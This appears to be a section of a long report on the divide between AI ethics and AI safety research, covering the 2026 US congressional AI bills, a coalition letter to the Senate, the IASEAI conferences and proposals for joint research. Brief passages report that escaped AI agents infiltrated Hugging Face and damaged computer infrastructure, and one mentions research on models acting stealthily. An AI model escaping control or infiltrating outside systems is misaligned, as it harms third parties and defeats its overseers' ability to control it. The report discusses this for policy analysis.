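The federal debate in September 2026 began with more agreement than California's had. Days after Jacob Coxon's warning, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies to slow the development of more capable models. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed.

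Gold and Wu wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that the executives' apparent unity hid the fact that lawmakers had no consensus. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the midterm elections.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated. He said companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he asked in the same post when the leaders of an industry had ever called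 for regulation that would bankrupt them.

Neither man cited disagreement among scientists to justify his position. With his question, Trump invited people to discount the warnings because of who was giving them, and Prior (2026) reported in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* that other Republicans also doubted the industry's motives. Agreement among experts may therefore do little to persuade lawmakers who distrust all of them. However, the executives have money at stake and are not a representative sample of scientists, so their agreement is a weak test of how a real scientific consensus would affect lawmakers.

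National security experts, whom Republicans might find more credible, were also worried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed 111 of them, with support from the Future of Life Institute. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership. It is unclear whether the results reached the lawmakers who were worried about China.

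### The bills and what divides them

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that three bills on advanced AI had become the main proposals in Congress by 4 December. None has become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would evaluate models | Distinctive feature |
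|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government staff inside AI companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

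The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm others through actions the developers did not intend. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

State powers have been one of the main points of dispute. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that this made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version of FRONTIER, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The change on state laws may be the reason, but neither the bill nor her account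 of the talks confirms that.

Companies are divided too. In September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Gold and Wu. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself, a complaint many ethics researchers would recognise.

Party explains much, but not all, of the disagreement among lawmakers over AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, while Johnson warned against emergency action. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, while some Democrats preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting. Sanders also spoke at the same event as Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Another obstacle, according to eNCA, is that responsibility for AI is split among congressional committees that rarely act together.

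If lawmakers were split between ethics and safety, some would cite research on discrimination to argue against spending time on loss of control, and others would do the reverse. The published accounts of the September debate include no such exchange. Hashim and colleagues also describe no provisions on discrimination. The sponsors may have omitted it because catastrophic risk took up their attention, or simply because they wrote these bills for advanced models and left biased decisions to other laws.

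The executive branch acted without waiting for Congress to agree. In August the administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues wrote that by December, Schiff's licensing proposal would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The White House had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, although the president had called the danger a hoax three months earlier.

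### When a speculative harm happens

Newsom's distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks was easier to apply in 2024 than it is now. Loss of control had been a standard example of a speculative harm, but in 2026 an outside organisation suffered a small version of it when escaped OpenAI agents infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Anthropic reported a similar scare.

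A safety researcher can call the same incident a loss of control, a security official can call it a cyber-attack, and an ethics researcher can ask who is accountable for the damage and why outsiders had to bear the risk of a company's experiment. These descriptions are compatible, and they make it harder to say that ethics deals with real harms and safety with imaginary ones.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used the incidents to press for a vote on their bill, which would create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. In a letter that Solender reported, they wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such systems can damage computer infrastructure. Their claim was about cyber-attacks, not extinction. They had already introduced the bill in 2025, so the incidents strengthened their existing case for it.

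Johnson could accept everything in that letter and still call extinction overstated. Expert opinion about extinction may have changed after the incidents, but the surveys are too old to show it. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their questions in 2024, and the latest forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute date from before Coxon's warning. A new survey would need separate questions about temporary loss of control and extinction, because lawmakers can now find evidence for the first without believing in the second.

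## Attempts at joint work and the case against them

People have tried to join AI ethics and AI safety through shared policy demands, a broader idea of safety, a new conference and lists of joint research projects. These efforts have produced papers, meetings and a few experiments, but so far there is no good evidence that they have changed whom researchers cite or what governments do. Some of the objections to joining the fields are also serious.

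### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that researchers who worry about present harms and researchers who worry about advanced AI should cooperate through "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on what to do while setting aside the dispute over why. They recommend this when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

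Stix and Maas identify four promising subjects for joint work: the publication of research that people could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that shape what people believe and want. An ethics researcher and a researcher focused on the long term could support the same transparency rule for such tools for different reasons. The first may want to limit companies' power over their users, while the second may fear that one generation could use the tools to impose its values on all later ones.

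The historical evidence for this approach is thin. Stix and Maas illustrate their argument with three cases. In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar, California, and set shared standards for genetic engineering. A group of scientists who opposed missile defence agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited it. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. Because Stix and Maas chose these cases to fit their argument, the cases can't show that unity caused the successes. A fair test would also include cases in which experts were united and governments ignored them.

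Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to such an agreement. Since its limits are untested, it may break down without warning when AI changes. Settling early on one policy may also end discussions that would have led both sides to prefer another. And if the two sides are careless, they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything.

### The letter to the Senate

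A recent letter to the leaders of the US Senate looks like this kind of cooperation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed it on 16 September with 19 other organisations and five individuals. The signatories include safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and consumer and civic groups such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause.

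The signatories make three demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should have to evaluate advanced models.
- States should stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

They justify these demands by pointing to that summer's incidents with AI agents and to whistleblowers' accounts, which they say reveal "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

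The letter contains no request about discrimination, bias or fairness, and none of those words appears in it. The signatories do complain that companies release products that endanger users, and they list safety rules for children's use of chatbots among other measures that deserve attention. Meeting their demand about state powers would also protect state laws against biased algorithms, but they don't say so.

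None of the 20 organisations is primarily a centre for AI ethics research, so the coalition connects AI safety with consumer and civic campaigning. This is politically useful but does little to connect the two research fields. The coalition also differs from what Stix and Maas had in mind, because the signatories endorsed a shared reason, the risk of catastrophe. The letter includes a second reason, that companies can't be trusted to set their own rules. Many ethics researchers would agree with that and might have supported a letter based on it alone.

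The Senate letter may have left out discrimination for tactical reasons. The Senate was working on a framework for AI, and a short letter with few demands is easier to sign. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the broader aim of keeping humans in charge of AI. It also attracted a wider range of endorsers, including trade unions, religious organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Ethics and Governance Institute. At least eight of the organisations behind the Senate letter endorsed the declaration too.

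The letter's influence is hard to trace. All three main bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, but some Democrats wanted that anyway. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding federal standards that were the letter's main demand.

### Sociotechnical safety

Another approach is to change what safety researchers study. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued for this in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, not technical work alone, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

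Wang notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had already treated discrimination and bias as part of safety.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) turned the approach into a method with three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, researchers can first test how often a model makes false statements. They can then study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the model and how the product labels its output. Finally, they can examine whether trust in the news falls across a society, which depends partly on whether there are institutions that check facts. A model that does badly on the first test may still do little damage if the other two layers are sound, and a fairly accurate model could do a lot if millions of people trust it blindly.

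Weidinger and colleagues then collected every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most stopped at the first layer, and three quarters covered only text. They found 83 evaluations of stereotypes and related harms, but only four evaluations of any kind for audio and none for video. These counts are old and may be incomplete. The framework remains more useful because it gives researchers who study stereotypes and those who study dangerous capabilities the same three questions to answer.

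In November 2023, a workshop at Stanford brought together researchers from both fields. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who used a mathematical result from AI safety to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that a system that optimises only some of the things a person cares about can eventually make that person much worse off, because it sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. In the talk, Hadfield-Menell replaced the one person who cares about several things with several people who each care about one thing.

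Suppose a news app has 30 places on its front page and serves three groups of readers with completely different tastes. Each group starts with 10 places. If the developers train the app on clicks from only two of the groups, it will learn to give those groups 15 places each and the third group none. The third group loses the 10 places it had, which is worse than missing out on an improvement. Members of the audience pointed out that the argument depends on the groups wanting different things. If all three enjoyed the same football coverage, the third group would lose less.

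The workshop also heard early results from the public deliberation by Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and the team trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules Anthropic's researchers had written. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. This is one of the few joint projects with a measured result.

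Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not treat "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category in their study because they could not tell what the term means in practice or how such work differs from other safety research. They also suspect that recent calls for a sociotechnical approach have led safety researchers to mention ethical concerns without really combining them with their own.

### A joint association

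The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt to bring researchers from the two fields together. Its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The speakers and guests included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, two well-known researchers on the ethics and social effects of AI. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

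More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). The programme included human-rights work. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session with speakers from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and from WITNESS, a human-rights organisation.

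The *Proceedings of IASEAI Conference*, published in July 2026, list 58 items. One paper tests whether advanced models can act stealthily, another examines fairness in recommendation systems, and a third proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The association therefore publishes both kinds of work, but papers in the same volume need not cite each other. Roytburg and Miller, whose study also appears there, complain that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics into separate tracks.

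### Joint research projects

Roytburg and Miller end their study with three recommendations, the first of which is a set of shared benchmarks. The same test might require a model to resist jailbreaking and to treat different groups equally. Such a test would be useful as long as the two results stay separate, because a developer could raise a combined score by improving security while treating some users worse.

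Advocates of joint work want conference tracks and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Mixed review panels seem worth trying. But compulsory co-authorship would make the divide harder to measure, because homophily in co-authorship would fall even if each team had only added a name to its paper.

Their third proposal is to combine methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability tools to audit models for bias, and safety researchers could use participatory design to decide which values a system should follow. This proposal has produced the most results. Karvonen and Marks used interpretability to reduce bias in hiring decisions, and the 1,000 Americans helped write a chatbot's rules. Anthropic's staff took part in both projects, so neither depended on a new joint institution.

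Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five opportunities, based on the papers that already engage with the other field, and describe each in general terms. The table adds a task that a single research team could attempt.

| Opportunity | Possible research task |
|---|---|
| Agree on what evaluations can prove | Take one test for bias and one for dangerous capabilities, and check whether each score predicts what happens when people use the model |
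| Map conflicts between safeguards | Train four versions of a model (with a toxicity filter, with privacy protection, with both and with neither) and compare how often they refuse harmless requests in different dialects |
| Study security and access to open models together | Test whether protection against tampering also stops a small clinic from adapting a model to its patients' language |
| Study many AI systems at once | Send the same job applications to ten hiring systems built on one model, and count the qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
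| Bring public oversight into the race between developers | Compare how much testing companies do, for bias and for dangerous capabilities, when a rival has just released a model and when none has |

Training four versions of the model would reveal problems that neither safeguard causes alone. If the filter adds 2 percentage points to the refusal rate for one dialect, privacy protection adds 1, and the two together add 8, then 5 of those points come from combining them.

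The fourth opportunity is the most neglected, with only six papers engaging with the other field on it. Suppose each of the ten hiring systems wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten would reject the same qualified applicant would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If they share a model and make identical mistakes, the chance is one in five. An ethics researcher would notice that all ten systems reject a fifth of qualified applicants, while a safety researcher would notice that one flaw affects every system, which would matter just as much if the flaw were a security weakness. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal either problem.

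Both fields share an interest in public oversight, but it is a theme in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields and in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. It also appears in seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, so ethics researchers who engage with safety research on this subject seem more inclined to criticise than to collaborate. The numbers are very small, and they come from the language model's unchecked coding.

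### Reasons to stay apart

Separate fields can follow lines of inquiry that a joint programme might drop. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the two fields, accept that a forced synthesis could dilute the work of both. They add that staying out of the quarrel can help researchers concentrate and may protect their funding from political fights. Stix and Maas don't want a merger either, and think diversity is generally good for science.

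The political part of this argument has mixed support, because fairness research lost ground both at the American standards agency, which had combined it with safety, and in Britain, where ministers could treat the two separately. The scientific part is stronger, but researchers who never read each other's work can't compare their answers. Modest bridging, such as exchanging drafts or testing each other's methods, would let them compare answers while staying independent.

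A second worry is that the stronger side will absorb the weaker one. When Kamala Harris spoke about AI safety in November 2023, she included threats to individuals and vulnerable communities alongside threats to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that her speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". Chen directs policy at Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. The institute has also published a reading list in favour of sociotechnical safety, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, so its staff evidently think the word "safety" is worth contesting.

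Unequal resources make absorption more likely. All 13 people who wrote the three-layer evaluation framework worked at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh also lists the company as an affiliation. At the Stanford workshop, Google DeepMind researchers presented a study in which members of marginalised groups discussed how a chatbot should behave. Participants said it made them feel empowered. The audience asked whether a leading AI developer could claim democratic legitimacy for such a process when its own researchers had turned the discussions into rules. The speakers shared some concern about companies leading this kind of work.

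Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would answer that real bridging requires people to state their disagreements, for example in adversarial workshops, and that polite coexistence risks superficial borrowing. That is a sensible standard, but a well-funded partner can ignore it. Ethics researchers would have better protection if they controlled half of a joint project's budget and could publish a dissent. A study could compare what the same researchers wrote before and after collaborating with companies to see whether their criticism became milder.

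Ethics and safety researchers also sometimes want opposite policies, and setting aside their reasons doesn't resolve that. The clearest case is open model weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. A safety researcher may oppose publishing the weights of a dangerous model because nobody can recall them afterwards. An ethics researcher may want them published so that a few companies don't decide who can use AI and at what price. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Kapoor and colleagues' argument that open models are probably essential as insurance against a company changing its strategy.

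Some compromise is possible. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that developers can vary what they release, when and to whom, so auditors or universities could get access before the public does. The dispute also doesn't divide the two fields exactly, since some ethics researchers worry about who would be liable for harm from an open model. But a joint statement that avoids the subject only postpones the argument, because a regulator who has to permit or forbid a particular release will disappoint somebody.

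Finally, confrontation can be useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it reveals whose evidence counts and who gets to decide what "real" safety or "serious" ethics is. A collaborator who needs the next joint grant may hesitate to raise these questions. Critics have also forced safety researchers to defend the assumption that AI systems work well enough to escape control. The objection that they don't was fair for many products, but it has lost force since agents escaped in 2026.

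Interpretability is the best example of a useful argument between the two groups. The academics' public complaints may not have caused the later cooperation, but they clearly didn't prevent it. Confrontation also has drawbacks, as Cremer and Kemp found when they criticised their own field, and at its worst it turns into attacks on people's motives. Joint work doesn't have to replace criticism, provided that joint venues publish harsh papers as readily as friendly ones.

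### Do joint venues change anything?

There seems to be no study of whether joint venues change how the two fields cite each other. IASEAI's proceedings are too new for a useful citation count. Its attendees were probably already willing to read the other field's work, so simply comparing their citations with those of non-attendees would make the conference look more effective than it is.

The first conference offers a way round this, because people had to apply. If the organisers kept the applications, a researcher could compare people who got in with similar people who didn't, and count how often each group cited the other field before and after February 2025. If the share of such citations rose from 2% to 5% among attendees and from 2% to 4% among unsuccessful applicants, that would suggest the conference accounted for about one percentage point of the attendees' increase.

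Evidence on policy is just as scarce. After its first conference, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action that included binding safety standards and more public money for research, but no known law or budget can be traced to it. The International AI Safety Report is a better-documented case of joint work for governments, but its second edition dropped the section on bias despite having contributors from both sides.
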